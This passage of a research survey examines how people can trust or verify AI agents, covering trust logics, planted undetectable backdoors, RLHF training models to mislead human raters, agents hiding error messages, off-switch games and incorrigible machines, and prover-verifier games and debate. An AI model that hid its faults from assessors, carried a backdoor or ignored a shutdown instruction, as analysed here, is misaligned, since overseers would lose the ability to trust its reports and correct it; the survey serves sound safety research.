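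METR says that ordinary testing before release can't settle this question, because the answer requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that assessors examine a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse problems. Such access usually comes with conditions. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

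## Can reliability be proved from a model of the agent?

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test only samples an agent's behaviour. For example, the short program that checks payments compares two numbers and releases a payment only if it is no larger than the invoice. An engineer can prove from this rule alone that no overpayment gets past the program, whatever the agent tries, without running 30,000 tests.

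A similar proof about the agent itself would need an equally exact description of the agent, including what it can do and what it might choose to do.

### A logic for trust

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) provides a logic for making exact claims about trust, such as "Alice trusts Bob to degree at least 0.7 to share the money". The modeller lists the system's possible states, the actions open to each party and the probability of each result. She also lists each party's possible goals and intentions, and how likely the others think these are. A program called a model checker can then work out whether a claim is true in the model.

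The logic separates ability from willingness, as Castelfranchi and Falcone do. Competence trust is the probability that the task succeeds if the trustee adopts the best intention open to him. Disposition trust is the probability that it succeeds under the worst intention he might actually adopt. Both are averages over the situations the truster thinks she might be in.

In an extended version with the same title, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) work through a small trust game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If she invests her money with him, he turns their combined $15 into $40. He then either splits it evenly, $20 each, or keeps it all. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an "investor", who cares about long-term profit, or an "opportunist", who always keeps the money. An investor shares if he is more than 70 per cent sure that Alice is an active type who likes to invest.

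Once Alice has invested, the checker finds her disposition trust that Bob will share as follows:

1. It works out what an investor would do. Bob initially thinks Alice is active with probability 2/3. An active Alice invests with probability 0.9 and a passive one with probability 0.3, so after she invests his probability is (2/3 × 0.9)/(2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7. This is above 0.7, so an investor shares.
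2. It finds the histories that Alice can't tell apart. In one Bob is an investor and in the other he is an opportunist, each with probability 1/2.
3. It finds the lowest probability of sharing in each history, which is 1 for the investor and 0 for the opportunist.
4. It averages these values, which gives 1/2.

Alice's competence trust is 1, because either type of Bob could share if he chose to. But she puts the probability that he will share at only 3/8, because she doesn't know the investor's rule and thinks Bob would share three times in four.

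The difference could affect her decision. Investing returns $20 or nothing, and she can keep $10 by not investing. At 1/2 she would be indifferent, but at 3/8 she would expect only $7.50 from investing and should keep her money. Disposition trust is higher here because it uses a fact about Bob that Alice can't observe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an alternative definition that uses Alice's own probabilities for Bob's intentions. It would give 3/8 here.

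Rare failures can also lower disposition trust sharply. If an investor kept the money one time in 100, keeping it would be an intention he might adopt, and Alice's disposition trust would fall from 1/2 to 0. A person with a threshold of 0.7 can tolerate occasional failures, so she would often learn too little from this measure.

The logic can also express reliance, under the name "dependence". In the 2019 version, a truster depends strongly on a trustee if the trustee's choice of intention can determine whether the probability of success reaches a required level. She depends weakly on him if she expects better results from his actions than from her own best actions. In the delegation example, the person always succeeds alone, so she never depends weakly on an agent. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time is still worth using, because it saves her effort. Huang and colleagues suggest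 adding rewards to the model, which would allow it to include that saving.

### The cost of checking

Huang and Kwiatkowska prove that no algorithm can decide every claim in their logic, even if the claims concern only one agent's beliefs. An agent's beliefs depend on everything it has observed so far, so if the interaction can continue indefinitely, there may be infinitely many beliefs to consider, even in a system with few states.

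Restricting the claims makes the problem solvable. If they cover only a bounded number of steps, the time needed to solve it grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem. Another restricted version puts no limit on the number of steps, but allows only one truster and no beliefs about other beliefs. The memory needed to solve this version grows moderately, though all known methods for problems this hard can take exponential time.

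The fastest version runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It can check, for example, whether a truster will probably come to trust an agent completely (to degree 1) once some fact has become permanently true. But it can't check whether her trust will reach 0.7, because it handles only complete trust.

The worked example has just 39 states. Each independent yes-or-no fact that a modeller adds doubles the number of states, so 40 such facts produce about a trillion. Huang and Kwiatkowska left building a working tool to future research.

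### Actual trust

*Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking what an agent can do now instead of relying on its reputation. Its example is a delivery vehicle that has completed its past deliveries but now has a low battery. If the vehicle had succeeded 18 times out of 20, its estimated chance of success under the Beta model would still be 0.86.

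Under their definition, an agent trusts a group to bring about a result if two conditions hold. In every state that the truster can't distinguish from the real one, the group must have an action that guarantees the result at the next step, whatever anyone else does. The result must also be among every member's declared intentions. A truster may therefore trust two agents but stop trusting the group when a third agent who intends the opposite joins, even if the first two could still bring about the result by themselves.

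A guarantee is a strict requirement. In an example from Akintunde and colleagues, a sender transmits a 0 or a 1 over a faulty channel and waits for the receiver to acknowledge it. They conclude that the sender trusts the receiver from the start to deliver an acknowledgement, but they consider only the states in which the message has arrived. The sender can't yet distinguish these from the states in which the message hasn't arrived and the receiver has nothing to acknowledge. By their own definition, the sender should not trust the receiver yet.

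The person in the delegation example doesn't need a guarantee and would gladly use an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Actual trust either holds or doesn't, so it would exclude that agent. Akintunde and colleagues plan to add degrees of trust.

The definition also assumes that each agent's declared intentions are true and never change. This is reasonable for a delivery vehicle that follows a fixed program. For the agent that profits from shirking, the proof would assume what the person most needs to establish. Akintunde and colleagues describe finding out an AI system's intentions as an open problem.

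In return, actual trust is easier to check. An algorithm can always decide whether it holds, which is not true of Huang and Kwiatkowska's full logic, and existing model checkers can handle the problem. Akintunde and colleagues had not yet tested how well this works in practice.

### What a proof must connect

To prove that a real agent is reliable, an engineer needs a specification of exactly what counts as acceptable behaviour and a model of how the agent's actions affect its environment. The engineer also needs a feasible way to show that the real program, and not just a simplified description of it, meets the specification in that environment.

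The payment blocker meets all three conditions because its job is narrow. The specification is that no payment exceeds its invoice. In the environment model, every payment must go through the blocker, which receives the correct invoice. The program is short enough to reason about directly. But the proof doesn't show that the invoice is genuine or that the firm hasn't already paid it, because the specification covers neither.

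The trust game is not linked to a real program. Because the modeller wrote down the rule that an investor follows, the checker can show that the investor shares. Nobody writes down such rules for a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. An engineer could describe the language model as an "investor" and prove many things about that description, but she would still have to show that it matches the model's behaviour.

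### Rice's theorem

No program can correctly check every agent against every specification. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether an agent will ever overpay a bill. For any program P, we could build an agent that runs P and then overpays a bill. This agent overpays exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

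The theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, such as the payment blocker. It also allows a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", as long as it is never wrong when it approves a program. Engineers can then write programs that the checker can approve, for example by using only loops that are certain to end.

The main obstacle to verifying a single reply from a language model is the number of possible prompts, rather than Rice's theorem. A model that takes a prompt of limited length and performs a fixed number of calculations always finishes, so in principle a checker could try every prompt. But if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 fragments each. A practical proof must cover huge numbers of them at once, so the prover has to find and use some regularity in the model.

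### Faults that an inspector cannot find

Sometimes an inspector cannot find a model's fault in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how someone hired to train a model can plant a backdoor, a fault that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test that only queries the backdoored model can distinguish it from a clean one. For some kinds of model, this is true even if the inspector can see all of the model's internal numbers.

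This limits proofs as well as tests. An efficient verifier that never wrongly certifies a model as free of backdoors cannot certify the faulty model. It must also almost always fail to certify the clean one, because otherwise it would distinguish between the two, which the result rules out for these kinds of model.

The result concerns deliberately planted faults and doesn't show that ordinary training produces equally well-hidden ones. The trainer also can't plant one if the client controls the whole training process, including its random choices. And a backdoored agent can't overpay a bill if every payment has to go through the blocker.

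### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of protection to much more capable systems. It uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm or, if neither is available, an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

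The verifier can check the AI's outputs, for instance by requiring a proof with each one. This can support a guarantee about the AI even if nobody understands how it works.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. ChatGPT underwent months of evaluation, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares current AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent. The comparison supports looking for a theory of AI systems, but it doesn't show that an equally good one exists.

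One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could make complicated plans that reliably work, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second reply is weaker, because a dangerous AI might rely on a model that no human can inspect. The AI also needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do.

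Their other reply is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 10,000, this is 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and falls below 0.7 after about 3,570.

Somebody still has to justify the value of ε. Under the 3/n rule, supporting a value of one in 10,000 by testing requires about 30,000 steps without an error. The proof therefore replaces much of the testing of the agent with testing of the world model. This can be a gain, since engineers can reuse a tested model of a bank's payment system for many agents, and there is no reason to expect the payment system to behave better during a test. However, the limit must hold in the situations the agent brings about, and an agent that searches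 through many plans may pick one precisely because the model is wrong about it.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the verifier consider a set of actions a person might take and require safety under all of them. For the bill-paying agent, this could mean assuming that the clerk who reviews payments might approve anything. The guarantee would then hold even if the clerk were careless, but its proof could not rely on the clerk to catch the agent's mistakes.

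Writing the specification can be just as difficult. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from hitting things or keeping a drone within a safe region. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. To check that, the verifier would need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues say is difficult when its internal workings are opaque.

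## What fails when the assessor understands less than the agent?

Few tasks are specified exactly enough for a proof. Usually an assessor accepts or rejects the finished work, so the truster's record of an agent's successes is a record of the assessor's approvals. The assessor may be the truster or another program.

### What an approval rate shows

Let s be the share of the agent's work that is good, and let f be the false-pass rate, the share of bad work that the assessor accepts. If she accepts all the good work, then

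approval rate = s + (1 − s)f.

Very different agents can have an approval rate of 95 per cent:

| True success rate s | False-pass rate f | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

With a delegation threshold of 0.7, the person in the delegation example should use an agent that succeeds 90 or 95 per cent of the time, but not one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. More data won't help her tell them apart. After 10,000 tasks she would know the approval rate to within about half a percentage point, and all three rows would still fit it. Using the Beta model would be worse, because she would become almost certain that the agent succeeds about 95 per cent of the time.

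Solving the equation for s gives

s = (approval rate − f)/(1 − f),

so she can work out s only if she knows f. At 95 per cent approval, the agent meets her threshold if f is below about 0.83.

Measuring f requires a better way to identify bad work than the usual assessment. Experts could re-examine a sample without a time limit, or a tester could insert work with known faults and count how often the assessor accepts it. Planted faults give an accurate estimate only if they are as hard to spot as the agent's own.

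### Why the false-pass rate rises

The capability gap is the difference in ability between an agent and its assessor on the assessed task. As the gap grows, the agent makes fewer mistakes that the assessor would recognise, and most of the remaining mistakes are ones she can't see.

Suppose 20 per cent of an agent's work is bad. Half of the bad work has obvious faults, which the assessor always catches, and half has subtle faults, which she misses nine times in ten. She approves all the good work. Her false-pass rate, the share of bad work she approves, is 0.45, and she approves 89 per cent of the work overall. A better agent makes no obvious mistakes but just as many subtle ones. The false-pass rate doubles to 0.9 and the approval rate rises to 99 per cent, although the true success rate has only risen from 80 to 90 per cent.

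This rise in f does no harm in itself, since 9 bad pieces of work in every 100 tasks get through in both cases. But if the agent had made its obvious faults subtle instead of removing them, 18 bad pieces in every 100 would get through, and the approval rate would be 98 per cent, almost the same as for the better agent.

Training on approvals rewards an increase in either s or f. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If s is 0.5 and f is 0.4, the approval rate is 70 per cent. Training could raise it to 80 per cent by increasing s to 0.67 or f to 0.6, and the ratings wouldn't show which had increased.

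### Feedback from someone who sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of training mathematically. In their model the agent observes everything that happens, but the person rating it sees only part, such as a log file. She forms a belief about the rest, estimates how much each course of events was worth, and tends to prefer the one with the higher estimate. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. With unlimited ratings, it therefore produces the behaviour that looks best to her:

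apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Lang and colleagues prove that if training picks a policy that looks better to a human rater than the best policy but is actually worse, the rater must overestimate it by more than they overestimate the best policy, underestimate it by less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. They call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real value to make its good work visible. "Deceptive" describes the rater's errors and implies nothing about the agent's intentions.

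One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message is worth −3, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because nobody knows to repair it. An installation is then worth 1.5 on average if the agent leaves the messages visible and 0.5 if it hides them.

If the log is silent, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software, which would be worth 0. If she thinks a hidden failure is 20 per cent likely, she values a silent log at −1. Hiding messages then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, so training favours it. Training would favour open installation if she thought a hidden failure was more than 60 per cent likely.

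Too much suspicion also causes problems. An agent may learn to produce long logs that nobody wants to read, just to prove it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could try to correct for what the rater can't see. This sometimes recovers the true values, but in other cases even unlimited ratings leave them ambiguous. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer can learn only an average value for the two from the ratings. In four small simulations, the correction found the best behaviour three times, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. The problem would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly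 and knew precisely how the agent behaves, but such a rater could judge the agent without looking at any of its work.

### Measuring assessors' errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. One small language model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each. The assessors earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

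| Task and source of the training reward | False-pass rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-pass rates only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model no longer making easy mistakes.

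Increases of this size could reverse a decision to delegate. Suppose an assessor accepts every correct program and approves 80 per cent of an agent's programs overall. With the false-pass rate from before training, the agent's true success rate would be 0.72, just above the delegation threshold. With the false-pass rate after training, it would be 0.62, which is below the threshold.

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. This happened even though the students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far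 less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal signals. In earlier research, such a detector was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on the models trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance. A tester who measures f with planted faults could be misled in the same way.

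These false-pass rates come from assessors who worked quickly and models far weaker than those of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to find, so the rates could be higher or lower today. An assessor needs to measure f again for each new combination of agent, task and reviewer.

Safety arguments can depend on a false-pass rate that nobody has measured. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case that assumes AI systems used inside the company will face oversight at least as strong and effective as human employees do. The review counters that Google DeepMind asserts this standard without demonstrating it. The safety case doesn't specify the reviewers' roles or how quickly they could intervene. The review also notes that DeepMind accepts that an AI with superhuman coding or hacking skill could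 evade human understanding without much stealth.

### The off-switch game

A person who can't assess an agent's work in advance might still hope to stop the agent when something goes wrong. But if the agent can disable its off switch, she can stop it only if it leaves the switch alone and relies on her judgement.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine aims to maximise the person's payoff but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the machine off.

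Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always knows which it is, she approves only the good action, so deferring to her is worth 6. If she errs at rate x, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − x) × 10 − 0.4 × x × 10 = 6 − 10x.

Deferring stops being worthwhile once x exceeds 0.4, which is how often the machine would be wrong if it acted on its own best guess. With equal stakes on both sides, the machine should defer only if she errs less often than it would. A machine that was 95 per cent sure the action was good should act alone if she errs more than 5 per cent of the time. A growing capability gap therefore weakens the case for deference, because the machine becomes more certain and the person judges its proposals less accurately.

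Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. This is true even if the machine is very confident. For a person who sometimes errs, they assume that the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

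σ² × (average rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action's value rises) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the machine's best guess).

If she approved at random, the first term would be 0 and the machine would have no reason to wait. One example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and would learn almost nothing from the toddler's use of an off switch, so it shouldn't offer one.

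Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident machine is hard to correct. A designer can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident machine achieves little.

### When the machine has private information

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a perfectly rational person whose payoff the machine shares. In their example, she wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system she has. The machine knows whether its deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

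| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for approval, her best rule is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. She then knows that the code is modern whenever the machine asks, and the average rises to 1.75. So even a machine that shares her aims sometimes does best by acting without her approval.

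Garber and colleagues prove that a machine never needs to defer to a person if it knows everything she knows, and can always defer if she knows everything it knows. Both results hold even if neither knows the full situation.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant of the file example with three system versions, the machine should always defer to her if she knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the full number, it should run one type of code without asking. The average payoff then rises from 1 to 1.33, even though she has less control.

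If the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, it can again always defer. But in the model, the human understands everything the machine tells her, and a large capability gap makes that doubtful. When the number of possible messages is limited, adding one more can even make the machine defer less.

Asking for approval may also fail because the person doesn't take the request seriously. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors reveal a partly collapsed shelf bracket. The robot is about to retrieve an item, which would be worth 430 on average with a sound shelf and −840 with this one. The operator can't read the sensors and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. By her own estimate, the retrieval is worth

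0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,

so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask and carries out the harmful retrieval.

If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it, and the loss would be 100 instead of 840. Tong shows that she can learn this over repeated rounds from the results she sees and the robot's earlier requests. The robot in this model shares her aims. A robot with other aims could find a hazard and not ask, and its silence would look like a sign of safety.

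### Errors in the machine's view of the person

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small chance of human error can remove the incentive to defer. An assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and waiting for a perfectly reliable answer is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If the possible gain and loss were the same size, it could tolerate errors up to 10 per cent. The threshold is lower here because a bad hotel would do little harm, while a mistaken refusal would usually lose a lot.

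Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. At an error rate of 2 per cent, an assistant that heard Alice's answer and then made its own choice would make the booking regardless of what she said. Some agents even have reason not to listen. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it, and one that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly may prefer not to learn.

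The game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. But if people can make mistakes, the machine's willingness to defer depends on its prior beliefs about what they want, and a machine with a strange prior could confidently overrule everyone. Neth argues that these prior beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify as what people want.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a programming error, using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general theory behind the off-switch game. With probability 0.1, the machine's formula for human payoffs contains a sign error. In half of those cases, it takes an action that loses the person 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the machine isn't worth using. Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the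 faulty machine calculates that it should ignore the instruction.

If the machine is hard-coded to shut down on command, the person can get an average of 0.9. Carey therefore prefers safeguards that depend on one small, verified module, such as the blocker that stops overpayments, to those that need all the machine's beliefs to be right. However, his faulty machine may still find a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works, leaving the person no better off than before.

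Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit of their model, in which the person is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If there were another source, the machine might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead gives the machine a reason to defer through the rewards it learns. The machine doesn't need to be uncertain about human aims, but its deference depends on those rewards being right.

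### Which assumptions the capability gap breaks

Many of the calculations for trusting or verifying an agent assume that the truster notices bad work. If she knows f, she can sometimes correct for it:

- **Testing.** The tester needs 1/(1 − f) times as many runs that look clean, which is ten times as many when f is 0.9.
- **Random checks.** In the inspection game, checking 20 per cent of tasks deterred cheating. If a check misses cheating with probability f, the required rate is 0.2/(1 − f). This is 40 per cent when f is 0.5. When f is above 0.8, even checking every task isn't enough.
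- **Repeated dealings.** In the repeated trust game, the agent stayed honest if the chance of another task was at least 0.5. If each act of shirking goes unnoticed with probability f, that chance must be at least 1/(2 − f), or 0.91 when f is 0.9.

The gap affects each kind of model differently:

| Model | Assumption that fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Track records | The truster can tell success from failure. | The same calculation works for results that anyone can see, such as whether a payment arrived. |
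| Deference | She knows how the expert's estimates relate to the truth. | She can still score forecasts of events she will observe, without knowing how the expert makes them. |
| Reputation and inspection games | She can detect cheating well enough to punish it. | She can still predict what an agent will do if she knows what it stands to gain. |
| Worst-case models | She knows how informative an honest adviser would be, or what patterns the agent could find in the data. | She can still limit the options open to the agent and audit simple totals, such as the share of patients treated. |
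| Statistical tests | She recognises every failure. | The bound still holds for failures that are plain to see, such as a crash. |
| Proofs | She can specify good behaviour and model its effects. | A proof about a narrow safeguard holds however capable the agent is, if the agent can't bypass the safeguard. |
| The off-switch game | Her overrides are more reliable than the machine's own best guess. | The machine still has reason to defer on matters she knows more about, such as her own preferences. |

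## Can a weaker verifier check a stronger agent's answers?

Some answers are so much easier to check than to produce that an assessor can know her false-pass rate in advance, however capable the agent is. Suppose an agent multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns a table C. The textbook method takes a billion multiplications. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 takes far fewer:

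1. Choose a column r of 1,000 zeros and ones at random.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and accept C if the two final columns match.

Multiplying a table by a column takes a million multiplications, so one round takes 3 million. A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the table AB − C has a non-zero entry in some column j. Switching the jth entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two final columns, so at least one of the two values exposes the mistake. A wrong C therefore passes a round at most half the time. The probability that it passes twenty rounds is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million, and the twenty rounds take 6 per cent of the work of multiplying the tables.

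A cleverer agent can't improve these odds unless it knows r before it answers. It could then pick a wrong C that still gives the right result for that column.

### Proof by questioning

For harder claims, the verifier may have to question the agent. One example is the claim that two networks of numbered points joined by lines are different, meaning that no renumbering turns one into the other. If they are the same, the agent can show which point corresponds to which, and anyone can check. But there is no known short proof that always works when they differ. Instead, the verifier can secretly pick one of the two networks at random, shuffle its numbering and ask the agent which one it was. If the networks differ, a strong enough agent can always tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, so its chance of answering twenty such questions correctly is again below one in a million.

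This is an interactive proof, an idea from the mid-1980s. A prover argues for a claim, and a verifier with limited computing power questions it and then accepts or rejects. The system must have two properties:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it except with some small probability, whatever its strategy and however great its computing power.

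The verifier can check claims that it could not work out alone. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, recounts Adi Shamir's 1992 result that interactive proofs exist for every problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, even if the time grows exponentially. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The verifier needs only polynomial time.

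Shamir's result places no limit on the honest prover's computation, so a real agent may be unable to do the work the protocol requires. Later protocols require only polynomial work from the honest prover but cover a smaller class of problems. Others are sound only against provers with limited computing power, which is a weaker guarantee when the prover is more capable than the verifier.

### Models that prove their own answers

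An agent that can find an answer may still be unable to prove it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to do both. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of multipliers 3 and −1, since 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. It never accepts a wrong answer, because any number that divides both starting numbers must also divide the result of the equation, so no common divisor can be larger than that result.

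| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not tested |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The first model is the most accurate, but its 99.8 per cent is an average, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular answer is wrong. She can tell from an accepted proof, because soundness holds for every input and every prover.

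Whether that is worth the lost accuracy depends on the stakes. Suppose the person in the delegation example could use such models for her task, check proofs without effort and redo any unproved work herself. The last model would give her an average of 0.96 × 9 + 0.04 × 5 = 8.84, slightly less than the 0.998 × 10 − 1 = 8.98 she would get by accepting everything from the first model. She should prefer the proofs if each undetected failure did further damage of more than 70. She should also prefer them if her problems might differ from those in the accuracy test, because she would see a drop in the share of answers proved but not a drop in accuracy.

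Amit and colleagues had to write the verifier by hand and train a separate model for each ability. They report that developers have widely adopted the reinforcement learning method. Even if a model was trained with a verifier, a user has no guarantee that a particular answer is correct unless she runs the verifier on it.

### Training a prover and a verifier together

When nobody can write an exact verifier, a developer can train one. In a prover-verifier game, one model learns to produce solutions and another, usually smaller, model learns to judge them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They prompted the prover to play one of two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect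 solutions that convinced it. After each round, they retrained the verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far.

The researchers first trained a model only to give correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than before. The helpful prover trained with the game became more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions remained as easy for people to judge. It was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that researchers call the legibility tax.

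The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked it with new sneaky provers, which needed more and more training to succeed. But the researchers describe these attacks as far from complete, so the experiment doesn't show that the verifier is sound against every prover of that size. The sneaky prover's errors also grew subtler, and in a pilot study with design flaws, people caught fewer of them.

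The game worked with verifiers that were trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training in the game became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

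*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the prover into one model that solves the problem and another that translates the solution into a form the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training and no legibility tax. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also trains its verifiers, and contrasts them with the hand-written ones in self-proving models. A trained verifier can cover tasks that nobody knows how to specify, but developers must measure its false-pass rate, and a stronger prover could raise that rate.

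### Debate

A second agent can help the verifier by looking for mistakes in the first agent's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to compare every destination, because only one debater can win, which gives each a reason to raise the best objection to the other's answer.

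The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues show how this could work with prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500:

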